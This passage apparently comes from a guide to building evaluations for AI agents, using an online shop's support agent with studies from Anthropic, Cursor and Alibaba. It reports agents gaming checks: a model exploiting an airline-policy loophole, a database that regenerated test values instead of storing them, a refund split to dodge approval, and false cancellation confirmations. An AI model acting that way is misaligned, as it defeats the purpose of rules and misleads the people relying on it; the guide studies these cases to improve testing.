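The team doesn't write an eval for the biggest group yet. The agent has no way to remove a single item, so a test would fail every time and the team would learn nothing new. The repeated questions may also be easy to fix, since nobody had told the agent to reuse what the customer has already said. Husain and Shankar advise saving automated graders for failures that remain after this kind of fix. The team does write an eval for the two customers who changed their minds, because cancelling an order that somebody wants is much worse than asking for an email address twice.

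For the failed cancellations, the test copy of the order system rejects the agent's request, and the trial fails if the agent then tells the customer that the cancellation succeeded. Code can confirm that the order is still live, but a person or a language model has to read what the agent told the customer. For the wrong orders, the simulated customer has several open orders and describes one by its contents, date or price. Code checks that only this order changed. In the third eval, the customer agrees to the cancellation but changes their mind before the agent acts, so code checks that no order changed.

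The counts are only a rough guide to how often each failure happens. The team picked the traces for variety, so a failure found in 8 of 100 traces may not occur in 8% of all sessions. The team also noted only the first failure in each trace, which makes late failures look rarer than they are. For example, a false confirmation comes at the end of a conversation, so if the agent had already asked for the email twice, the trace is grouped under that earlier failure.

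### Which traces to read

The way a team picks traces affects which failures it finds. The table applies four common methods to the shop.

| Method | Traces the shop would read | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any 100 sessions from last month | Rare failures may not appear at all |
| Clustered | A few sessions from each group of similar ones | Unusual requests look more common than they are, and the choice of groups affects what turns up |
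| By complaint | Sessions that customers rated badly | Leaves out failures that customers don't notice or report |
| By outlier | The longest sessions, or those with the most tool calls | Leaves out short failures and includes long sessions where nothing went wrong |

A random sample is the only one of the four that directly estimates how common a failure is, but it needs to be large to catch rare failures. If a failure happens in 1% of sessions, there is about a 37% chance that 100 random traces contain no example of it (0.99¹⁰⁰). So when new traces stop revealing new problems, the team has probably found the common failures but may have missed rare, serious ones. To find those, Husain and Shankar suggest searching for signs that often accompany them, such as retries or a particular sequence of tool calls.

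Complaints can be a badly misleading guide to how common each failure is. Suppose that in 1,000 sessions, the agent falsely confirms 80 cancellations and asks 70 customers for details they have already given. Half of the 70 leave a bad rating, but only 5 of the 80 do, because the others believe the agent. Repeated questions would then draw seven times as many complaints as false confirmations, although they are slightly less common. Anthropic's engineers add that feedback leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong.

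Teams can also have a model flag traces that look like failures, but it will mostly find kinds of failure it can already recognize. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend exploring widely at first, relying more on such signals later, and keeping some random traces in every batch. They suggest reading at least 100 new traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual ones each week in between. A mature product may need a full review only once a month.

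Some teams aren't allowed to read their users' traces, which may contain private data such as a hospital's patient records. In that case, Husain and Shankar would first look for customers or test users who agree to share some sessions. If there are none, experts who do have access can correct the agent's output as part of their normal work, and the team can use those corrections where the rules permit. The team can also remove personal details from traces, but redaction tools miss some of them, and the edits can remove whatever caused the failure. Husain and Shankar treat invented requests as a last resort.

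### Turning a failure into a task

A trace records a single run. To turn it into a task, the team also has to recreate the situation the agent was in. For the shop, that means the customer's orders as they stood that morning and anything she had said earlier. This can be hard. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark from real sessions with the agent OpenClaw, note that requests often depend on the user's own computer setup.

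Leaving out a project's history can make a task much easier. *ARE-bench* (Huang, 2026) contains 75 tasks from researchers' own projects. Each starts from the complete workspace as it was when the researcher made the request, including outdated versions and failed attempts. Three models each passed about 69% of the tasks when graders checked only general standards and the required deliverables. When graders also checked whether the agent had respected earlier decisions and existing files, the same models passed between 28.4% and 40.0%. Some of that drop is automatic, because an agent has to pass every check and the second grading had more of them. But the second grading also showed a gap of almost 12 points between models that had scored about the same, which would matter to a team choosing between them.

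Anthropic's engineers recommend starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. They find that teams put off building evals because they think they need hundreds. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set of tasks is enough to detect. If a fix takes the shop's agent from passing 15 of 30 tasks to passing 27, it almost certainly helped. Changes to a mature agent tend to have smaller effects, and a rise from 27 to 28 could easily be luck, so its eval needs more tasks and harder ones.

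Teams can find good tasks in the checks that developers already do by hand before each release, the bug tracker and the support queue. Anthropic also encourages product managers, salespeople and customer success staff to add tasks themselves, with a coding agent's help if they can't program. The team can then decide which tasks to write first by ranking them by their effect on users.

A set made from failures can't measure how well the agent serves customers overall. An agent that passes half of the tasks it used to fail may still succeed on 90% of ordinary traffic. To estimate that rate, the shop would need to grade a random sample of all sessions, including those that went well.

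The set also needs cases where the agent should not take the action being tested. When Anthropic built evals for web search in its Claude app, it wanted the model to search for things like the weather but to answer a question like "who founded Apple?" from memory. If the eval had contained only questions that need a search, a model that searched every time would have got a perfect score. The shop's eval likewise needs both customers who want to cancel and customers who only ask whether they could still cancel tomorrow.

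### Capability and regression sets

Anthropic's engineers distinguish capability evals from regression evals. A capability eval contains tasks the agent still struggles with, so its pass rate should start low. A regression eval contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop means a recent change has broken something. The video-editing company Descript, for example, regularly runs separate evals for quality and regressions.

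A task that helps a team improve its agent can later become a check for regressions. Suppose the shop's agent respects a customer's change of mind in 4 out of 10 trials. The team changes the harness so that the agent has to confirm again just before it cancels, and the agent now passes nearly every time. The task no longer helps the team improve the agent, but they can use it to check whether a new model brings the problem back. The team should score the two kinds of task separately, because in a combined score, five new successes on hard tasks would hide five new failures on easy ones.

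Husain and Shankar are less keen than Anthropic on keeping tasks that always pass. They suggest running them less often or retiring them, starting with the expensive ones. The two recommendations conflict mainly when grading is expensive. A database lookup costs almost nothing and can run after every change for years. A test that hasn't failed in six months is harder to justify if a language model has to grade each trial and people have to keep checking its grades.

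As a team changes the tasks in its eval set, new scores stop being comparable with old ones. An agent can improve all year and still score 70% in both January and December because the team kept adding harder tasks. For long-term trends, Husain and Shankar recommend also tracking business figures, such as how many customers leave.

### Products without users

A team that hasn't launched yet has no traces to read, but it can have a language model write requests. If the team just asks for test queries, it tends to get generic and repetitive ones. Husain and Shankar's method is to decide first how requests should differ. The shop might choose three dimensions:

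- What the customer wants: to cancel everything, to remove one item, or to find out whether cancelling is possible.
- Where the order is: in processing, packed or shipped.
- How she identifies it: by number, by description, or only as "my order".

These give 27 combinations. The team first writes about 20 combinations by hand, which forces it to think about what customers might need. A model can then produce more and, in a separate step, turn each combination into a message. For example, "Remove one item, packed, by description" might become "hi, can you take the blue lamp out of my order? still want the rest". Separating these steps keeps the model from phrasing every request alike.

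The team can also generate every combination and filter out the ones that make no sense, which covers unusual cases. If most combinations would be nonsense, it's better to have the model propose plausible ones directly, although it will miss some rare situations. Either way, the team runs the requests through the real agent and reads the traces as it would for requests from real users.

Teams can't use invented requests to measure how common a failure is. The test might include each of the 27 combinations once, even if half of the real customers want the same one. The wording may also be unrealistic, as it was for the overly polite simulated customers in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment. Husain and Shankar warn that models are especially bad at imitating specialised documents such as legal filings, dialects with little written text, and user groups poorly represented in training data.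 They advise comparing invented requests with real ones as soon as the product has users.

Even after launch, invented requests remain useful for testing known failures that rarely happen. For example, the shop can simulate the order system crashing during a cancellation rather than wait for it to happen.

### CursorBench

Cursor builds its main eval, CursorBench, from its own engineers' work. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. This gives Cursor a real request and a solution that somebody kept. Many tasks come from the company's internal code, which models are less likely to have seen in training. The task descriptions are deliberately short, like the requests in the SWE-chat data, and AI agents grade the solutions because a vague request can have many good ones.

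Cursor replaces tasks every few months as developers' habits change. Tasks in the third version, CursorBench-3, involve about twice as much code and twice as many files as those in the first, and now include investigating production logs and running long experiments. *AlphaEval* (2026), which turns the requirements of companies that use agents into automated tasks, likewise argues that production evals have to keep changing, whereas people usually build a benchmark once. According to Epoch AI, CursorBench also covers planning, code review and questions about a codebase. Such requests often leave no committed code to trace, so Cursor presumably finds some of them another way.

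The method is biased because it is most likely to miss the requests that agents handled worst. If an agent's work was so bad that the developer threw it away, there is no commit for Cursor Blame to find unless the developer tried again and got something usable. Cursor's engineers also know the tool far better than most of its customers do.

Cursor compares its eval results with experiments on live users, partly to catch changes that look fine to a grader but annoy developers. Jain reports that CursorBench's model rankings match these experiments more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. In one experiment, Cursor removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, and found that the tool matters most for questions about large codebases. Knowing this, a team could add more of those questions to its eval.

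The agency Digital Applied (2026) notes that Cursor hasn't published the tasks or said how many there are. It also reports that Cursor's own Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%, so the company at least didn't build a test that its own model wins.

Another coding company couldn't simply reuse CursorBench, even if Cursor released it. For *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions from engineers who use JetBrains' programming tools and studied the third of them in which the user sent at least three messages. Users often switched between kinds of work within a session, such as asking about the code, planning a change and then running something. When Titov compared these sessions with three public collections, the mix and order of tasks differed markedly in each. He concludes that no single mix is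 realistic for everyone, and that benchmark developers should state which use their benchmark is meant to match.

The format of a session can also affect cost. In a pilot on 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Titov found that having the agent work through each task in several steps roughly doubled the cost without consistently changing how many it solved. A team whose users work step by step could therefore badly underestimate its bills if it tested only with single requests.

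Replit, which lets people build software without writing code, chooses its models with a benchmark it designed around how customers use the product. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 web products, modelled on widely used software, that an agent builds up through 241 feature requests. Replit published eight of the products, which lets outsiders inspect how the benchmark works, and kept nine private, which protects them from ending up in training data.

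### RealReplicaBench

Alibaba.com, a marketplace where businesses buy from suppliers, built its eval from customers' work instead of its own staff's. The company offers an AI agent called Accio, and the team behind it released RealReplicaBench, now named CommerceAgentBench. The Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克, in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低* (roughly, "A counterintuitive truth: agents still rarely succeed in real work"), describes how the team narrowed down its data:

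| Stage | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Complete conversations with the agent | About 1.6 million |
| Workflows extracted from them | 200,000 |
| Workflows with high commercial value | About 2,000 |
| Tasks that the team could reproduce and grade clearly | 107 |

That is about one task for every 15,000 conversations. The biggest cut, from 200,000 workflows to 2,000, selected for commercial value, so the set leans towards work where mistakes are expensive. The last step probably removed a lot of work that depends on taste or on other people's reactions, such as a price negotiation with a live supplier, which is hard to reproduce.

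In one task, a purchasing manager comes back from a few days away to about 300 emails. The agent has to find the best supplier for an aluminium laptop stand among 20 candidates. The specifications are spread over ten emails, and some change along the way. The same supplier may write from different addresses, and some different suppliers have similar names. The agent also has to label the winning quote, flag three suspicious emails that ask for payment to a new account, draft a reply, schedule a meeting and save a summary in a set format.

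When the agent finishes, code runs 42 checks on the mailbox, drafts, calendar and summary file, and the agent gets credit only if it passes all of them. If an agent had an independent 98% chance of passing each check, it would pass all 42 only about 43% of the time. Catasta found a similar gap on ViBench 2.0, where the three strongest models passed up to 98% of the individual test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Dana would still be better off with 41 correct results than with none, unless the one mistake was missing a fraudulent email.

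Claude Opus 5, the best model in the blogger's results, completed 65 of the 107 tasks. In *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?*, Alibaba.com president Zhang (2026) gives the top score as 61.7%, which would be 66 tasks. The harness again made a difference, as only two models passed more than half of the tasks in a general-purpose harness, but six did in Accio's own.

Zhang was most surprised that different models led in different kinds of work. One was best at market research and requests for quotes, while another was better at settling claims. He recommends choosing a model for each job and letting agents work unsupervised where pass rates are high. But the conversations fall into seven categories, so 107 tasks would give each category about 15 if spread evenly. With so few tasks, a pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of around 25 points either way, so some of these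 leads may be luck. A business should test its agent on more than 15 claims before letting it settle them unchecked.

### Should a team write evals before the feature works?

Anthropic's engineers recommend eval-driven development, in which a team writes evals for a planned ability before the agent has it and then works until the agent passes. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this. Because a language model can fail in endless ways, they expect teams to guess badly about which failures will occur and write graders for problems that never do. They would instead write evals for failures that somebody has seen.

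Anthropic argues that writing a test exposes disagreements about what the product should do. Two engineers can read the same specification and interpret an edge case differently. At the shop, one might assume that the agent should cancel a packed order and the other that it should refuse. They will quickly discover that they disagree if they have to write down the correct result. Anthropic warns that teams that wait to write tests may have to work out from a live system what success was supposed to mean.

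Anthropic also builds some features in the hope that models will be able to handle them in a few months. If the evals already exist when a new model comes out, running them shows which of those features now work. This is a good reason to write evals early for a company that plans around future models, but a weaker one for a company that needs its agent to work right away.

Neither side offers an experiment comparing the two approaches. Both rely on experience with their own projects and those of companies they have worked with, where each approach has sometimes succeeded. Descript built its evals around three demands that were clear from the start: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. The app-building company Bolt started building evals after its agent was already widely used, and had a working system within three months.

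The two sides also agree more than they appear to. Anthropic wants the first tasks to come from real failures where these exist, and Husain and Shankar accept an early eval for a specific rule, such as never mentioning competitors. So when to write an eval depends largely on whether the team can already say what a correct result is. The shop can write a test before launch that its agent never cancels anything without a clear yes. It can even write a test for removing a single item before the tool to do that exists, because it knows the database should show the remaining items unchanged. It can't yet say what makes a good explanation of the returns policy, since people's idea of a good answer tends to change as they read more answers.

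Some unnecessary evals also waste more work than others. If a database check turns out to be unnecessary, the shop has lost perhaps an hour. A language-model grader for explanations needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly upkeep, by Husain and Shankar's estimate, so the shop should wait to build one until it has seen customers misunderstand the policy.

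## How does a team decide what counts as a correct output?

Suppose the online shop now lets its support agent handle refunds. Before launch, the team writes one criterion: "The agent handles the refund request correctly." Everyone agrees with it because it doesn't define "correctly." The shop's returns policy is more specific: customers can return unused items within 30 days for a full refund, and an employee has to approve refunds of more than $200. But the policy doesn't specify what the agent should do when a customer reports on day 34 that a lamp arrived broken.

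### Why a written specification falls short

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the difference between what people want and what they have written down the requirement gap. They list four ways it can arise, all of which could affect the shop:

- Omission: the policy doesn't mention damaged goods.
- Ambiguity: the 30 days could start with the order or with the delivery.
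- Conflict: the shop also promises to settle every refund in one conversation, which is impossible if a colleague has to approve it.
- Change: the shop starts selling made-to-order sofas, which it can't resell.

Careful drafting would catch some of these problems, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that it can't catch them all, because people often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state the rule behind their judgment. People also discover some of what they want only when they see an agent's output. For example, a company might not realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid out its first four-figure one.

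Human workers fill many of these gaps from experience. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to build a database with a memory budget of 8 GB. The agent's first working version used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test. The researchers had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free. Once they added a field for this to the specification, the same agent left about 15% free.

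### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who had built products with language models try to write down what they wanted from a model's outputs. They gave the participants 100 tweets that GPT-3.5 Turbo had processed. The model's instructions were to pick out up to three well-known people or things in each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for these outputs while thinking aloud.

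In a tool called EvalGen, a language model suggests criteria for judging outputs and the user edits them. The model then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, as code or as a prompt for another model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the versions that best match the user's grades.

Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided to pass those in which most of the items were proper nouns.

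When a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. Both got the same check, which only looked for the hash character, so it matched one person's grades but not the other's. A third participant began to doubt the hashtag rule after seeing outputs of both kinds, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

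Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria and found this useful, though people who graded first still refined their criteria later. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have led participants to final criteria, because they were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs, and new outputs could change the criteria again. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong.

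The study is small, and most participants worked on a task the researchers chose. The participants may have had less settled views about tweets than a returns manager has about refunds, but the returns manager hasn't seen what the agent will do either.

Drift isn't always an improvement. The participants who changed "all" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. When the shop relaxes a criterion, it should therefore write down why a customer would accept the result, and regrade the outputs it has already judged.

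The guide on hamel.dev, which Shankar co-wrote, advises teams to read some outputs before writing a detailed rubric. Reviewers who work through a list of criteria may overlook problems that aren't on it. The guide's example is an agent that passes refund requests to a person exactly as the policy requires. The team might notice how frustrating the process is for customers only after reading a few conversations.

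The shop follows this advice and reads its refund traces, making free-form notes as it did for cancellations:

- "Lamp arrived smashed. Refused because it was day 34."
- "$480 rug, passed to a colleague as it should be. He asked three times when he'd hear back and got no answer."
- "Offered store credit and she took it. Never found out she could have had her money back."
- "$300 refund sent as two payments of $150, so nobody had to approve it."

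The team can't tell from the original criterion whether any of these is a failure, so it groups its notes and replaces the criterion with four checks. The agent has to correctly decide whether to refund, send the right amount to the right place, get approval when needed, and tell the customer what happens next.

A language model can suggest such checks, and eight of the nine participants in the EvalGen study were pleased with its suggestions. The team still has to choose among them. In a separate experiment, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with a fully automatic tool on 100 product descriptions. When the researchers chose the criteria, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automatic tool's nine checks caught 49%. Each set wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On medical summaries, choosing the criteria reduced the number of checks from five to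 three, but the three caught no more bad outputs than the five.

### How to test a criterion

Anthropic's engineers suggest that a task is good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt and could pass the task themselves. The same test applies to each grading criterion. Experts would probably agree on whether "the agent gave a date by which the customer will hear back", but they would probably disagree on whether "the agent was helpful about the delay".

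Even benchmarks designed by experts can contain faulty tasks. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set have known faults, such as wrong answer keys, contradictions with the airline's policy and ambiguous descriptions.

Writing a reference solution can expose some of these faults. Someone at the shop completes the refund by hand in the test copy of the order system, and the team runs the grader on the result. If the grader rejects it, either the grader or the task is wrong. Anthropic's engineers also say that when a strong model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken.

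Everything the grader checks should be clear from the task. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that an agent could be asked to write a script without being told where to save it, and then fail because the tests checked a particular location. Real users leave out a lot of information, and a test can fairly do the same if the agent is able to find out what it needs. For example, a customer who writes "want my money back for the lamp" won't recite the returns policy, but the agent can read the policy in its instructions, look up the delivery date and ask whether the lamp was damaged.

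Anthropic's engineers prefer to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, since agents often find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. If the shop's grader required the agent to look up the order before the policy, it would fail an agent that looked up the policy first. But some steps matter in themselves, such as the identity check before a refund. To decide which steps to require, the shop can ask whether it would object if an employee skipped them and still got the right result.

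### The airline loophole

It can be hard to agree on the right result. In one τ2-bench task, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to change his flights. The airline's policy doesn't allow this, and the benchmark expects the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole instead, so it failed the task.

The policy lets passengers in any class change cabin, and lets those outside basic economy change flights, so the model planned to upgrade the customer first and then move his flights. In other trials, it cancelled the reservation and made a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification.

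Anthropic has described this behavior in two different ways. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade a legitimate solution that the benchmark marked as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. The post adds that in other contexts, such behavior could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying a rule or score in an unintended way. The model's system card describes the upgrade as a permitted path to an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent. If one company can describe the same result in both ways, two experts could easily disagree about whether it is correct.

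The right answer depends on why the airline has the rule. If basic economy is cheap because it is inflexible, the airline may be glad to let a customer pay for flexibility by upgrading. But Anthropic notes that the agent could also downgrade the customer afterwards. He might then get the flexibility for almost nothing, which would defeat the purpose of the cheap fare. The airline could reasonably allow the upgrade and forbid the downgrade, but a test that accepts only a refusal can't distinguish between the two.

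Once the airline has decided, it can put the answer in the agent's instructions. Anthropic found that the model stopped using loopholes when the policy included the aim of preventing changes by any route.

Anthropic also fixed the loopholes and other faults in the airline tasks. Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were practically tied on the original tasks, at 70.1% and 70%, but scored 87.8% and 77.4% on the corrected ones. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models. It has an interest in corrections that raise its models' scores, but it submitted these corrections to the benchmark's developers.

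The shop's $300 refund in two payments is a similar case but easier to decide. The approval limit exists so that a person sees large refunds, and splitting the payment defeats that purpose without giving the customer anything extra. The team rewrites the rule so the limit applies to the total refunded on an order.

### The database that stored nothing

In the airline task, the test failed an agent whose work some people would accept. Tests can also pass work that people would reject, as happened when Liu and colleagues had a coding agent build a fast key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, the agent's database suddenly became about six times faster and still passed all the correctness checks.

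A surprised reviewer read the code and found that the agent's database didn't store the test values. The benchmark generated each value from its key and a small seed (a starting number), so the database kept a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the test looked it up. The answers were always right, but the database would have been useless for storing users' own data.

Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom worked on this project, identify two faults. The requirements didn't state that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, which the researchers admit hadn't occurred to them. The test values were also predictable, unlike real data. The researchers call this kind of mismatch between test conditions and the real world the model gap, where "model" means a model of the environment rather than a language model. They recommend fixing both the requirements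 and the test data, because fixing only one would leave the other fault in place.

A reference solution wouldn't have exposed this problem, because a genuine database passes the same tests. A team therefore also needs examples of bad work that its grader must reject. Krentsel and colleagues suggest having reviewers look for solutions that meet the written requirements but defeat their purpose. The shop's examples can include the split refund and a trace in which the agent announces a refund it never made.

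A shortcut can be wrong for one user and right for another. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, the keys were whole numbers with hardly any gaps, so the agent used each key as a position in a list. This was very fast but would break if the keys were names, and the researchers treated it as a hack. They note that if a user's keys are always such numbers, the team should write this into the specification, which would make the same code a legitimate way to specialise.

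### Pass/fail, scales and partial credit

Once the shop knows what it wants to check, it has to choose how to record the result. Husain and Shankar advise against using a scale from 1 to 5 instead of pass or fail. Reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and tend to choose the middle to avoid a hard decision. Husain and Shankar also say that a team needs more examples to detect a change on a scale, but that depends on how inconsistently reviewers use it. If reviewers applied all five points consistently, a scale would usually need fewer examples than pass or fail, because it records more about each one.

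The more practical argument for pass/fail is that reviewers must say what would make an output unacceptable. If the average rating of the shop's refunds rises from 3.2 to 3.7, the team can't tell from the average what improved for customers.

Anthropic's engineers favor partial credit for tasks with several parts. In their example, an agent that identifies the customer's problem and verifies her identity but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The customer gets no refund either way, but partial credit shows developers that the first agent is closer to working.

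A team can record such progress with several pass/fail checks. Instead of rating an answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, for example, Husain and Shankar would check separately for each of five expected facts. The shop does this for three refund trials:

| Check | Trial A | Trial B | Trial C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Payment | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Approval | Pass | Pass | Pass |
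| Next step | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Trials B and C both pass three of the four checks. In trial B, the agent only failed to tell the customer when her money would arrive, whereas in trial C it sent the money to someone else's card. Scoring both trials at 75% would hide this difference.

Husain and Shankar suggest using the share of examples that pass every check as the single overall figure, which is one in three here. They also suggest grouping checks by how serious a failure is. The shop decides to block a release if a check on decision, payment or approval fails, and to tolerate some failures on next steps for now. Two of the three trials pass all the blocking checks. The shop could instead weight each check, but it would then have to decide how many missing dates are as bad as one payment to a stranger.

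### Who decides?

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", the final word on quality. For a support agent, *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) suggests the director of customer service. Other people can still contribute, but the team doesn't have to negotiate every verdict. If a team seems to need five experts to judge a single conversation, the product may be trying to do too much.

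The expert should know what users need, so the expert often isn't an engineer. Husain and Shankar would ask the expert whether the customer has an appointment, rather than whether the tool call succeeded, and would show the booking next to the trace. The expert also needs the authority to settle policy questions, or quick access to someone who has it. An engineer can work out that an upgrade gets around the airline's rule, but only the airline can decide whether to allow it.

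When only one person grades the outputs, nobody can tell whether the standard is high or the reviewer is strict, as with the pytest patches in METR's study. That person's standard can also shift over time without anyone noticing. The shop can check for this by having its director regrade 20 old traces after a few weeks without seeing the earlier verdicts.

A company that works in several fields or countries may need several experts. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know the users' language and culture can't reliably judge tone from a translation. Even when one person decides what counts as correct, it can help to have a colleague label the same traces once, because the disagreements show where the rubric is unclear.

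### Measuring agreement

The shop's director and its returns manager each label the same 100 refund traces as pass or fail, without discussing them first:

| | Manager: pass | Manager: fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director: pass | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Director: fail | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 traces. This sounds good, but two people who pass most traces will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

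κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The director and the manager each pass 70% of traces. If they did so at random, both would pass a trace 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would fail it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so pₑ is 0.58. Then:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 0 means that two people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The director and the manager are about halfway between. They agreed on 80% of all traces but less often on failures. Of the 40 traces that at least one of them failed, both failed only 20. With only 100 traces, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.71.

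The correction matters most when failures are rare. Suppose both had passed 78 traces, both had failed 2, and the 20 disagreements were again split evenly. They would still agree on 80%, but chance alone would produce 79%, so kappa would be only about 0.05. Because kappa depends so much on how common failures are, a team shouldn't directly compare kappa from a set of mostly good traces with kappa from a set chosen for its failures.

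Kappa measures how much raters agree, so it can't show whether they are right. Two raters who share a misunderstanding will have a high kappa. If they had looked only at the answers from the database that stored nothing, neither would have objected to it.

### Turning a dispute into a rule

After independent labelling, Husain and Shankar have the labellers meet to discuss the cases they disagreed on. For each one, the labellers look for the rubric wording that led to the conflicting verdicts, and for a rule that would settle similar cases. They add that rule, a definition or an example to the rubric and relabel the affected traces. If they still disagree, the expert decides and records the reason.

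In eight of the ten traces that the shop's manager passed and the director failed, the agent offered store credit and the customer accepted it without learning that she could have had the money back on her card. The manager passed these traces because the customers seemed satisfied, but the director failed them because the customers might not have been satisfied if they had known about the card refund. The shop adopts the director's view and adds a rule that the agent must mention the card refund before the customer chooses.

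When the manager changes those eight labels to fail, the two agree on 88 traces and kappa rises to about 0.73. They also have to check the 60 traces they both labeled pass, since some may break the new rule. Labeling a new batch tests the rubric better, because they have already discussed the answers to the old one.

The team also adds the rule to the agent's instructions. Otherwise, the agent would lose marks for not guessing a rule that two people at the shop had to meet to decide.

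After a few such meetings, the single sentence that the shop started with has become this rubric:

| Check | Passes if | Borderline cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | The agent refunds unused items within 30 days of delivery and items that arrived damaged, and refuses other requests | Broken lamp reported on day 34: refund. Lamp unpacked but never plugged in: counts as unused. Rug that the customer stained: refuse |
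| Payment | The agent refunds the price paid to the original card, or as store credit if the customer chose it knowing about the card refund | Customer asks for store credit before the agent mentions it: the agent must still mention the card. $80 lamp bought with a 10% coupon: refund $72 |
| Approval | A colleague approves the refund if the total for the order is over $200 | $300 refund in two payments of $150: fail. Two separate orders of $150 each: no approval needed |
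| Next step | The agent tells the customer what will happen and by when | "A colleague will be in touch": fail. "You'll hear from us by Thursday": pass, even if the colleague then forgets |

The borderline cases clarify much of what counts as correct. Most people would agree on the rug that the customer stained, but without the example they might not agree that a lamp is still unused after someone has unpacked it. The shop should fix the problem of the colleague who forgets to call, but it shouldn't count against the agent.

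Code can check most of the payment and approval rules in the order system. The next step requires an employee, an outside labeller or a language model to read the conversation.

If the shop uses a language model to turn its policy into a rubric, Lorica (2026) recommends in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that the model list any assumptions it added and any ambiguities it couldn't resolve, and that an expert confirm the result. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) also requires a person to approve the written criteria for software that agents build, because checking the software against those criteria can't show whether the criteria were right.

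The rubric still doesn't cover made-to-order sofas, so two careful labellers could reach different verdicts when a customer first asks to return one. The director will have to decide whether the shop takes it back, and the team will add the decision to the policy, the agent's instructions and the borderline cases.

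## When can labelling be handed to outsiders?

The shop's director and returns manager had to read many conversations, and argue about some of them, to write their refund rubric. Applying it is a much bigger job. If the agent handles 1,500 refunds a month and each conversation takes three minutes to read, checking them all takes 75 hours. Outsiders can often apply the rubric well once the team has settled it, but they are badly placed to work out what the rules should be.

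### The case for keeping error analysis in-house

Husain and Shankar argue on hamel.dev that outsourcing error analysis is usually a big mistake. People who don't know the product tend to label its outputs superficially. An outsider would probably have passed the store-credit conversations, since even the shop's own manager did at first.

An expert also knows things that the rubric leaves out. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers wrote criteria for pictures of objects such as the guide canes that blind people use. A co-author who hadn't dealt with the study's participants then applied the criteria. One required the cane to have "sections that are a white color". The co-author took this to mean at least two white sections, while the rubric's designer would have accepted any. Without the context, the co-author also read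 another criterion as a ban on all embellishment. This was only one person, but a hired labeller would probably have known even less about the project.

Outsourcing also separates the people who see the failures from the people who can fix them. An engineer who reads a conversation where the agent asks twice for an email address the customer has already given can guess which instruction to change. That is much harder to do from a contractor's report that lists only "repeated question: 7%".

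To save an expert's time, Husain and Shankar suggest having the expert spend an hour talking colleagues through a handful of traces and explaining the reasons for each verdict.

Husain and Shankar allow some exceptions. Outsiders can do mechanical checks, such as whether a message contains a phone number, once the team has defined the rubric. They can also do work that requires a skill but no knowledge of the product, such as judging a translation. A company can also hire outside experts to serve as its in-house experts. The flashcard company AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its system's medical content. Husain and Shankar don't count this as outsourcing, because it brings the missing expertise into the team.

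Labelling can therefore be handed to outsiders who already have the knowledge it requires. AnkiHub could hire people who knew the medicine, but the shop won't find outsiders who already know its returns policy.

### How OpenAI organised its labelling

OpenAI relied on recruited experts for all three of its reviews of coding benchmarks. In each one, software engineers judged whether tasks were fair:

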